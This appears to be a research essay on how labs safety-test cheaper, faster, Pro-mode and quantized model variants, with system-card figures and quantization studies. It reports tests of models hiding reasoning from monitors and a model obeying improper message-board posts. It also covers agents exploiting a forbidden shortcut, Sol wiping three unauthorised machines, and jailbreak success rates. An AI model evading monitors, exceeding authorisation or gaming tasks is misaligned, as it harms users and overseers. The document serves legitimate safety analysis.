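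OpenAI says it left GPT-6 Luna out of the tests of disguised reasoning because earlier cards had left Luna out too. Those tests ask a model to change its written reasoning in some way, such as by alternating capital and small letters, to see how well it could hide its thinking from a monitor. Luna's absence from earlier cards isn't evidence about how the new model would do, but the omission may well be harmless, since the ability seems to grow with model strength. Among reasoning traces of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 23.2%.

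OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Luna scored higher than GPT-5.6 Luna on five of six tests of behaviour towards users under 18. It scored lower on the sixth, which concerns self-harm, and on the general refusal test for sexual content involving minors. Neither drop is statistically significant, so chance could account for both, and in tests with few prompts chance can account for fairly large drops. Both tests would be worth repeating with more prompts, given the subject and Luna's release as the free model two weeks later.

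The October card shows why updated versions need fresh tests. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Luna scored 34.2% on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws in browser software. In October, 鲍 reports, Luna scored 48.5%, while Sol rose only from 66.3% to 68.85%. A change in the test conditions may explain part of Luna's jump. If the model itself improved, reusing the September result would have understated what the free version could do. Some tests also dropped out in October. The October card's contents list has no entry for harmful requests to agents (models that take actions with tools), which the September section covered.

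### When a weaker model can borrow a stronger model's results

OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. This decision relies on the argument that a weaker model can't do what a stronger one failed to do. OpenAI used the argument carefully, since Luna had taken the High tests itself and Sol had taken the harder Critical tests.

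The weak point in this reasoning is the step from one set of tests to the other. The High tests are mainly about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, while the Critical tests are about design and prediction, such as predicting how proteins will behave. A model can be worse at one and better at the other. GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6% on virology troubleshooting, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 55.5%, but on a test about how coronaviruses enter cells it scored 0.463, above both GPT-5.6 Sol (0.43) and Astra (0.45). All three were far below the threshold of 0.75, so the order made no practical difference, but it would matter if a flagship scored just below a threshold.

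Which model is weaker can also depend on how many tokens each one generates. On ExploitGym, the benchmark of turning known flaws into working exploits, GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both generated about the same number of tokens. With substantially more tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.3%, while GPT-6 Sol's best score was 22.1%. Developers who describe one model as weaker than another should therefore state the token budget, especially when the release is meant to let users afford more tokens.

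A lab can rely on a flagship's results to clear its cheaper siblings only if the flagship itself is below the threshold. Because Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI had to test GPT-6 Sol and Luna directly to show that they had not. It ran them on several hacking benchmarks, including one built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. Astra succeeded on 31.5% of those challenges, Sol on at most 5.5%, and Luna on none.

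Refusals and careful behaviour have no such ceiling, and the GPT-6 results show how misleading it would have been to judge them across the whole family by Astra's scores alone.

| GPT-6 family, September 2026 | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts refused, high-risk biology | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Jailbreak prompts refused, severe violence | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Jailbreak prompts refused, cyberattack | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
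| Tried to talk to unknown agents on a message board | 27% | 26% | 0% |
| Carried out an unauthorised action there | 0% | 11% | 0% |

In high-risk biology, 26.2% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded against Luna and 2.7% against Astra, a difference far outside the margin of error. Both models did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused only 5.8% of the prompts, although OpenAI notes that the attackers wrote them to defeat earlier models.

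In the more telling message-board test, a model working on a task comes across a board where other agents seem to be posting, and some posts urge improper actions. Astra never carried out the specified unauthorised action, but GPT-6 Sol did in 11% of the runs in which it found the board. If OpenAI had tested only Astra, the flagship, it would have missed Sol's behaviour.

Sometimes the cheaper model behaves better. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems that contained a planted shortcut they were forbidden to use. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use it in 59.6% of cases, and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%. A less capable or less persistent model may find fewer ways to misbehave. It may also refuse more requests of all kinds, which OpenAI suspects explains some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores for resisting jailbreaks. Testing only the flagship would not have shown whether the cheaper model behaved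 better or worse.

Safeguards are hard to carry over from one model to another. An activation classifier detects patterns inside one model, and because those patterns differ between models, OpenAI has to train and tune a classifier for each. A recall figure measured on Sol doesn't apply to Luna, which has no activation classifier.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

The clean record on dates is recent, and some of the worst earlier lapses involved flagship models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first version was experimental. But the public could use that version, so under the counting rule for online services, the delay is counted from the March release.

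Google was also slow to publish a model card for a cheaper model that spring. The technology news site TechCrunch reported on 3 April that Gemini 2.0 Flash still had no card, although it had been generally available since 5 February. The delay was therefore at least 57 days. This longer delay is weak evidence that Google treated cheaper models differently, because 2.0 Flash was a mixed release that also beat the older and larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on many benchmarks. Both cases are more consistent with Google being slow to publish in general than with it neglecting efficiency changes in particular.

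GPT-4.1 is just as hard to classify. It was cheaper than o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, and did worse on PhD-level science questions but better on a software engineering benchmark, so it was an efficiency change in science and a capability gain in coding. OpenAI released it to developers on 14 April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it wouldn't get a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI published some safety scores on a new web page 30 days later, on 14 May. Its staff defended the decision with the weaker-model argument, saying that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 in intelligence. That is a reasonable justification for the missing capability evaluations, but not for the month without refusal results.

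Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on launch day, 15 October 2025. In Anthropic's automated tests, Haiku 4.5 misbehaved less often than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic also judged it less dangerous in biology and related fields, and so released it with lighter protections than those two models. Luna was also tested promptly and given fewer safeguards.

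### Whether a test has ever stopped a cheaper model

Labs write system cards for models they release, so the cards are a poor source on models that failed testing. They do show how labs respond to serious findings. In every round of testing before the GPT-5.6 launch, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of cyberattack request, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those specific jailbreaks and released the model, although the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Since that result didn't stop the release of a flagship model, a worse refusal score is unlikely to stop the release of a cheaper model in the same family.

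Tests have changed the terms on which labs release cheaper models. Terra and Luna got stronger protections than earlier small models because their own test scores put them at High. The limited preview in June delayed general release by about two weeks, but the government had requested it, and it applied to all three models, not just the cheaper ones.

The closest a lab came to stopping the release of a cheaper model was in July 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's planned open-weight model for additional safety tests. OpenAI wanted the extra tests because it could not recall the weights once people had downloaded them. The model, gpt-oss, was weaker than OpenAI's best and cheap to run. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger of its two versions on biology and cybersecurity tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and found that it stayed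 below the company's High capability threshold. OpenAI released both versions on 5 August.

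## Faster and stronger settings of the same model

A flagship model and the same developer's cheaper models differ in size, training and price, so a gap in their testing could have several causes. Most of those causes are ruled out when a developer keeps the weights fixed and changes only how the model is run. Some of these changes make the system stronger, usually by using more computation for each answer, and others make it faster or cheaper.

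On 10 June 2025, OpenAI launched o3-pro, a setting of its reasoning model o3 that works longer on each answer, and cut the price of o3 itself by 80%. OpenAI said o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to o3's system card. It said the cheaper o3 was also the same model, running on more efficient software.

The safety claims for the cheaper o3 and o3-pro were therefore both carried over from the original o3. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, retested the cheaper o3 and found no difference in performance. This supports the claim that the model hadn't changed, though the benchmark doesn't test safety. Carrying over the safety claim was harder to justify for o3-pro, because OpenAI was charging ten times o3's new price for answers that were supposed to be different.

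### Why a Pro mode can change a test result

OpenAI's Pro modes use what the company calls parallel test-time compute. Usually, this means the model attempts a problem several times at once and the system selects or combines the results. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, at least one of four independent attempts will be correct 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The system would reach that success rate if it always picked a correct answer when there was one, but would stay at 30% if it picked at random.

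How well the base model's score stands in for Pro's therefore depends on how the test counts attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) counts a hacking puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A Pro mode that only picked the best of 12 attempts couldn't beat that score. On CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, OpenAI reports the success rate of single attempts, so a Pro mode could score higher. Pro's results on refusal tests are harder to predict, because a mode that picks the most thorough answer might pass over a refusal.

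### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the base reasoning model's results as "strong proxies" for the Pro setting and says the company did not rerun the safety evaluations on Pro. The exception was biology, where OpenAI measured Pro separately because the base model was near the High threshold and the company knew that parallel computing could raise some scores.

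OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published alongside GPT-5.4 Pro, covers the base model. That month, two outside researchers objected that OpenAI had published no safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro, which they said was probably the best system in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk.

They had noticed the gap by accident. While evaluating another model, they spent $6,000 running biology research tasks on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use the cheaper Thinking model. The scores were well above what they expected, and they could find no published safety results to compare them with. Their median guess was that GPT-5.2 Pro had led the field for at least two months on some dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful uses.

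Readers soon corrected parts of the argument. The practice went back at least to o3-pro, and others had complained about it then. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had pointed out that labs call the document a system card because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had asked for the charts to include o3-pro's own scores. The two researchers also accepted that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra machinery around it, rather than a separate model.

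One reply defended OpenAI by arguing that an attacker can build a rough version of Pro by asking the base model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. If the base model is safe even against people who do that, OpenAI's own version should add little danger. This argument is good only if the base model was tested with repeated attempts and selection, not just on single answers. OpenAI's biology exception for GPT-5 suggests that the company didn't think the base model's scores were always enough.

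The critics thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters would apply to it too. Their remaining complaint was that outsiders no longer knew how capable the strongest available system was. They proposed that an existing organisation set up a team of one to three people to test such systems soon after release, and named cost as the main obstacle.

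### What GPT-5.5 Pro's own scores added

Seven weeks later, OpenAI again called the base model's results strong proxies for Pro's, but said it tested Pro separately where that setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. The April card and OpenAI's August card for the updated GPT-5.6 models give these scores.

| Biology test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level that would cause concern |
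|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80% |
| General biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% | 30 points above GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Telling working protein binders from failures | 0.4% | 0.0% | 30% |
| Designing DNA to bind a given protein | 13.82% | 16.5% | 90% |

The score of 81.67% in the first row is weak evidence of a crossed threshold, because the test has only 60 questions and the score is 49 correct answers, one more than the 48 that experts reached by consensus. The result also made no practical difference, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology.

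The biochemistry result is better evidence for testing Pro separately. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 30.97%, so the base model improved by 1.35 points and Pro by 8.29. Someone who saw only the base model's score would have concluded that the release barely changed what customers could do in biochemistry. The extra computing didn't improve the result in protein binding, where the model almost never finds the right answer and the selector therefore has very few right answers to choose from.

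Much of the evidence for Pro was still inherited from GPT-5.5. OpenAI skipped the hacking puzzles for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already come close to the maximum score. OpenAI's results for attacks on simulated networks and for refusals of harmful requests list GPT-5.5 but not Pro. The outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also reported on GPT-5.5. For measuring lags, GPT-5.5 Pro counts as tested directly and on time for part of its capabilities, and its behaviour results count as inherited.

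More computing can also improve a model's performance beyond the settings that a lab sells. The UK institute allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and the model's performance was still improving at those limits. A capability score is therefore a lower bound, and a lab that wants to rule out a danger has to use a lot of computing in the test. OpenAI did so in its multi-day hacking campaigns with GPT-5.6 Sol. The campaigns followed many lines of investigation in parallel, so they probably cover most of what a Pro mode could add in hacking.

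For most of its other GPT-5.6 capability tests, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves that show how performance changes with reasoning effort, so readers can compare low-effort and high-effort settings on the same chart. The GPT-5.6 family also came with a setting called Ultra, in which the model starts sub-agents to share the work. Curves for a single model may not show how several working together would perform, and OpenAI doesn't discuss Ultra separately in the card's written findings.

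### Lowest effort for behaviour, highest for capability

Users of many current models can choose how much the model reasons, so labs have to decide which setting to test. For the versions of GPT-5.6 that it put into ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, OpenAI ran the behaviour tests at the lowest setting, which matches how most people use ChatGPT. It ran the capability tests at the highest setting, which is meant to give an upper bound on what a determined user could get out of the model.

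This convention prevents a lab from choosing whichever setting makes the model look safest on each kind of test. A model that reasons at length has more chance to recognise a disguised harmful request, so refusal tests run at high effort could miss failures that users of the quick setting would meet. Hacking or biology tests run at low effort could understate the model's abilities.

The August tests found failures. The new models were replacing GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast default model, so OpenAI compared them with the June version of that model.

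| Share of safe replies | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Long simulated talks about self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

All three of Sol's declines were statistically significant. OpenAI added a filter for graphic sexual content. For self-harm, it reported that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would keep monitoring after launch. It released the model the same day. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Sol's responses on self-harm got worse, because the offline test showed a decline, the trials reportedly did not, and OpenAI published figures only for the test.

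Measuring the effect of low effort would require testing a single version at both settings. Comparing these scores with July's would not show that effect, because the August models are different versions with different training.

The convention works less well for agents, whose worst behaviour may not occur at the lowest effort. In July, OpenAI reported a case from coding work in which a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others and wiped those. OpenAI suspected that such unwanted actions had become more common partly because Sol was more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts, which OpenAI's own staff often use. A behaviour test at the lowest effort could miss this problem, so agents need testing at both the lowest and highest efforts.

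OpenAI also saved some work by not rerunning its tests of whether the model could speed up AI research, on the grounds that the new Sol was about as capable as the July model. It skipped one of three Critical biology tests because the other two results were already below their thresholds, so the third couldn't change the verdict under its majority rule. Skipping a test saves money when only a yes-or-no decision is needed, but it leaves a gap in the scores for anyone tracking them over time.

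Shortening the reasoning also gives a monitor less to read. OpenAI found that monitors generally detect more as the visible reasoning gets longer, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* suggests that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

### Fast modes and faster chips

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that runs at up to 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. Anthropic's documentation describes it as the same model in a different configuration, with identical quality. OpenAI described the fast mode of Codex, its coding agent, similarly when it launched GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra also has a fast mode, at twice the speed for twice the price, according to The Next Web (2026). These settings count as efficiency changes, although they cost the customer more.

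Saying that a fast setting runs the "same model" is an assurance about the weights, which is weaker evidence of safety than a safety score measured in that setting. Such a score would be easy to overlook because OpenAI files its results by model. The recent entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and for an October update to Luna, but none has a speed setting in its title. Anyone looking for a fast mode's results has to search the card of the model it runs.

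Speed can matter even if every answer stays the same. OpenAI runs the hacking benchmark ExploitGym with time limits of two and six hours. A model writing 75 tokens a second can produce at most 540,000 tokens in two hours. OpenAI announced in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would also run at 750 tokens a second on chips made by Cerebras, which would raise that maximum to 5.4 million. Time spent waiting for tools would reduce both figures. Running the same weights on faster chips could therefore raise their score on a timed test. A person supervising an agent at 750 tokens a second would also have a tenth of the time to notice a mistake that they would have at 75.

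OpenAI had used Cerebras chips before, for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which it released on 12 February 2026 at more than 1,000 tokens a second. Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so the release changed the weights as well as the hardware. OpenAI said it had run its baseline tests for cyberattack and other capabilities and saw no plausible chance of Spark reaching High in cybersecurity or biology. The announcement did not include the test scores. The larger GPT-5.3-Codex, released a week earlier, had a full system card and was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

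Among the changes that left the weights alone, developers relied on inherited results in both directions.

| Change | Date | Developer's basis for safety or quality |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro (stronger) | June 2025 | Same underlying model; see o3's card |
| GPT-5 Pro (stronger) | August 2025 | Base results as proxies, with separate biology tests |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (stronger) | March 2026 | Card for the base model |
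| GPT-5.5 Pro (stronger) | April 2026 | Base results as proxies, with some separate biology and cyberattack tests |
| o3 price cut (cheaper) | June 2025 | Same model, more efficient software |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode (faster) | February 2026 | Same model, identical quality |

The table gives little support to the idea that labs neglect efficiency changes in particular. Inheriting the original model's safety results is easier to defend for faster settings, because developers intend them not to change the model's answers, while a Pro mode is meant to improve them. This defence assumes that the software running the model works as intended.

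### How Claude got worse with the same weights

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. In an account published on 17 September, Anthropic attributed the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

| Fault | Began | First fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
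| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Misconfigured Google TPU chips | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
| Compiler fault in choosing the next token | Late August | 4 September | Likely tokens sometimes dropped, confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5 |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic took 30 days to begin deploying a fix and finished doing so on Amazon's platform on 18 September.

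Two of the three faults involved efficiency measures. The stray characters came from an optimisation meant to make the chips run faster. The compiler fault was in an approximate method for finding the most likely tokens quickly. The method gave wrong results only for some batch sizes and configurations, and an older workaround had hidden the fault until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The third fault misrouted requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a capability gain, a version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once.

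Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups before releasing them to everyone. It gave several reasons why these tests missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so final scores barely changed. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, which made the reports look inconsistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the problem. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations, and promised more sensitive ones that would run continuously on the live service.

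Anthropic described a loss of quality, and its account doesn't report any change in refusals. A refusal test might not have detected one. Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests, and a fault drops the refusal's opening word in 1% of cases, so that the model complies. Harmful answers rise from 10% to 99% × 10% + 1% = 10.9%. On a test with 500 requests, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish the 0.9-point increase from noise. With millions of users, that increase could still mean many extra harmful answers.

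### Checking which model an API serves

Customers who use a model through an API, the interface programs use to send it requests, can't inspect its weights, but they can test whether its answers look right. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of Meta's open-weight Llama models, then compared the answers.

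Their method measures how similar the answers are, character by character. If both sets come from the same model, an answer from the service should resemble a reference answer as much as it resembles another answer from the service. The test statistic is

similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets.

If the three values were 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, for example, the result would be 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. Identical models would give a value near zero, and the researchers calculated how large a value chance alone could produce. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or a changed sampling setting, 77% of the time.

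In a summer 2024 test, 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The difference doesn't prove harm, and the test doesn't show whether the altered models refuse more or less. But customers of those 11 services who relied on safety tests of the original weights were relying on tests of a different version of the model, whether or not they knew it.

A mismatch can also be accidental. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared companies hosting OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The model scored about 93% on a mathematics competition with several of the hosts, but 80% on Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft engineer traced the shortfall to an old version of the serving software, which ignored the requested reasoning effort and ran everything at medium, so customers who had asked for the strong setting got a faster one.

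Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that audits relying only on text struggle to detect quantized substitutes, or a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. Outsiders also can't compare a service with a trusted copy when the model's weights are secret, as they are for Claude and most GPT models. They can compare the service's current answers with its past ones, or with those from the same model on another company's cloud, but they can't establish that any of these came from the version the lab tested.

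### What response times give away

A speed-up that doesn't change a model's answers can still create a privacy problem, because the time an answer takes may depend on private information. Ordinary safety tests check only the text, so they can't detect this timing problem.

With prompt caching, a provider keeps the cache from one request so that later requests beginning with the same text run faster. If customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess at another's prompt, and an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same text. Anthropic began offering prompt caching in August 2024 and OpenAI in October. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, February 2025) reports tests of commercial services from September and October 2024, which found caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. The tests took place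 within weeks of the two launches, but a provider can use caching without announcing it, so the exposure may have started earlier.

Speculative decoding leaks information in another way, through the size and timing of network packets. Several tokens arrive together when the small draft model guesses well, but only one at a time when it guesses badly. This pattern depends on how predictable the text is, and someone watching the network can see it even when the contents are encrypted. Carlini and Nasr showed in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (October 2024) that such patterns can reveal the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or help with code, with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language. A month later, Wei and colleagues reported that they could identify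 which of a known set of questions a user had asked, with over 90% accuracy across three kinds of speculative decoding.

Leviathan and colleagues published their method in November 2022, about 23 months before the first of these attacks appeared. Providers seldom announce when they start using speculative decoding, so the lag for any particular service is unknown. The proof behind strict speculative decoding covers only the choice of words in the output and does not cover their timing.

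Providers can close both leaks by giving up some of the savings. Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents one from probing another's text, though fewer results can then be reused. Sending tokens in fixed-size packets at regular intervals hides which of the draft model's predictions were correct, but delays some of the words that speculative decoding had produced early.

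## What compression does to a model's safety behaviour

Unlike caching or speculative decoding, quantization changes almost all of a model's weights, so a developer who releases a quantized model without safety-testing it is assuming that it will still refuse harmful requests and treat people fairly. These behaviours mostly persist at 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits, they usually persist for requests in English, but some small models have lost most of their refusals while still writing as well as before. Damage to these behaviours is common below 3 bits.

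### What quantization methods preserve

Instead of simply rounding each weight to the nearest value, the better quantization methods choose the rounding that keeps each layer's output closest to the original on a small amount of text, called the calibration sample. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the quantity to be minimised as

error = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²,

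where W stands for the layer's weights, X for the numbers that reach the layer when the model reads the calibration sample, and Q for rounding. Methods that compress only the weights leave X unrounded. Wee and colleagues calibrated on 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which is common practice.

Nothing in the formula protects refusals. A weight matters only to the extent that the calibration text uses it, and encyclopaedia articles contain few requests for help with a crime. As an invented example, suppose an "everyday" weight multiplies a signal of strength 1 in ordinary text, while a "safety" weight multiplies a signal of strength 0.01 in ordinary text and 1 in harmful requests. Rounding the everyday weight wrongly by 0.05 adds (0.05 × 1)² = 0.0025 to the error. Rounding the safety weight wrongly by 0.3 adds only (0.3 × 0.01)² = 0.000009, so the method will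 accept the larger rounding error in the safety weight to keep the everyday one accurate. When a harmful request arrives, that rounding error adds (0.3 × 1)² = 0.09, which is 10,000 times as much as it added in ordinary text.

The mixed-precision formats of llama.cpp have a similar problem. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that they set the precision of each part of a model by measuring errors on capability data, so they aren't designed to protect the parts that matter for bias. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, in Tech Policy Press, warns regulators that the problem is unlikely to fix itself.

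*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this mechanism. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But the extra error appeared across the builds generally, so it didn't predict which builds would stop refusing. The formula explains why refusals are unprotected, but rounding errors can also make a model more likely to refuse a borderline request.

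Wee and colleagues estimated how much of its safety training a model can lose when compressed. Fine-tuning had raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe conduct, from 50.3% to 62.6%. They stored both the weights and the intermediate results in 4 bits, which is harsher than compressing the weights alone. With the best existing method, the model scored 57.5%, losing about two fifths of the gain. Its average on 11 general tasks fell less, from 68.0% to 65.3%.

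Wee and colleagues conclude that ordinary quality measures are misleading about safety. Their results only partly support this, because among the four newer methods they compared on Llama 3.1, the ones that better preserved the model's ability to predict ordinary text also produced models that scored higher on SafetyBench.

These are all accidental effects, but a developer can also deliberately build a model that misbehaves only after someone quantizes it.

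### Refusals at 4 and 8 bits

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2025) reports some of the most alarming attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful instructions that a model follows. Llama-2-7B-Chat followed 0.3% of them at full precision. After 4-bit quantization by three methods that use additional training data, it followed 17% to 42% when that data was harmless, and 71% to 85% when the data consisted of ten harmful examples.

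The rounding probably caused only a small part of this, because all three methods' 8-bit builds did nearly as badly as their 4-bit builds. With LLM-QAT, for example, the model obeyed 15.1% of the instructions at 8 bits and 16.9% at 4 bits. The rounding steps are about 18 times finer at 8 bits than at 4, so the 8-bit build should have been far safer if rounding were the main cause. All three methods also train the model further, which is a more likely cause, since Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a little fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing.

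The fourth method, AWQ, involves no such training. Attackers can bring out harmful answers with unusual sampling settings, which change how randomly a model picks each token, and Chen and colleagues tested AWQ with six of them. Those settings also made the full-precision model less safe, so the fair comparison is between the two models at the same setting. At one setting, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 29.8% at full precision to 37.1% with 4-bit AWQ. Across all six, AWQ added 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points for Llama and 5.7 to 7.5 for Gemma 7B. These increases are substantial but far smaller than the jump from 0.3% to 42.4% that a reader might take from the paper's main tables.

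Kadadekar asked whether a developer can skip the safety tests if a quantized build still writes well. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to 7 billion parameters. According to an AI judge, the refusal rate changed by as much as 56.8 percentage points with AWQ and 51.4 with GPTQ, but by no more than 2.7 with Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format in llama.cpp.

In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points on the study's direct refusal measure, while a standard score for writing quality fell by less than two points or rose. In the worst case, Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, refusals fell by 68 points and the quality score rose by 8.5, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved it. Refusals fell less in larger models, by 21 to 23 points in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 12 to 16 in Mistral 7B. Even with Q4_K_M, Kadadekar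 rejected one of the six builds after combining the safety checks.

The main favourable result appeared in the same month, June 2026. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits. It covered 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks tokens), and a panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses. For seven of the nine models, 4-bit quantization with AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or reduced it. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest protection and whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

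Prasad and Pal found that temperature was a greater risk than quantization. At the highest temperature, their measure of decision instability reached 53% among the vulnerable models, even where average attack success had changed little. Quantization and high temperature generally didn't worsen each other's effects. A provider that tests a 4-bit build carefully but lets customers choose any temperature may therefore be checking the less important setting.

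Two other studies found small changes at 4 bits. Al Hakim and colleagues tested GPTQ and AWQ builds of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of harmful requests in English. In *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), the AWQ build of Qwen3-4B was slightly safer than the original on one refusal test, while a simpler 4-bit build was slightly less safe. Ferrara's refusal results for a larger Qwen model barely changed.

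| Study | Models | Result at about 4 bits, harmful requests in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B | AWQ raised attack success by 4.5 to 17.3 points |
| Kadadekar | Six, up to 7B | Refusals moved by up to 57 points (AWQ), at most 3 (Q4_K_M) |
| Prasad and Pal | Nine | Attack success the same or lower for seven |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Three, 7B to 8B | Attack success changed by −0.7 to +2.9 points |
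| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Compliance went from 14.7% to 11.0% (AWQ) or 19.0% (plain) |
| Ferrara | Qwen3.6-27B | Refusals went from 99.3% to 99.5% |

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev and colleagues compared 66 quantized versions of several models and found that no method was consistently the safest. With AQLM, Llama's safety held steady even at 2 bits, while Mistral's fell more. At 4 bits, AWQ and QuIP# hurt Llama's safety more than Mistral's. Methods that train the model during quantization did particularly badly, sometimes worse than models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. This fits the view that extra training did much of the damage in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

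Providers can cause similar damage by quantizing the cache of intermediate results, which leaves the weights unchanged. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 3%. The precision at which refusals collapsed varied by four bits between model families, and Xu and colleagues conclude that no bit width is safe for every model.

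### Stereotypes that refusal tests miss

Each item in BBQ, the usual multiple-choice test for bias, describes two people from different social groups and asks a question about them. Often the text doesn't contain the answer, so the unbiased choice is "unknown". *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports tests of three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters on 12,148 BBQ items, at five precisions with five runs each. At 3 bits, the models gave stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the items they had answered without stereotypes before compression, and they chose "unknown" 17.4% less often.

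An average score can hide such changes. If 10 answers in 100 become stereotyped and another 10 stop being stereotyped, the score stays the same even though 20 answers have changed. The bias tests in *Quantization Undoes Alignment* also gave the models a fixed set of answers, so they don't measure what a model would write about a social group in an open-ended answer.

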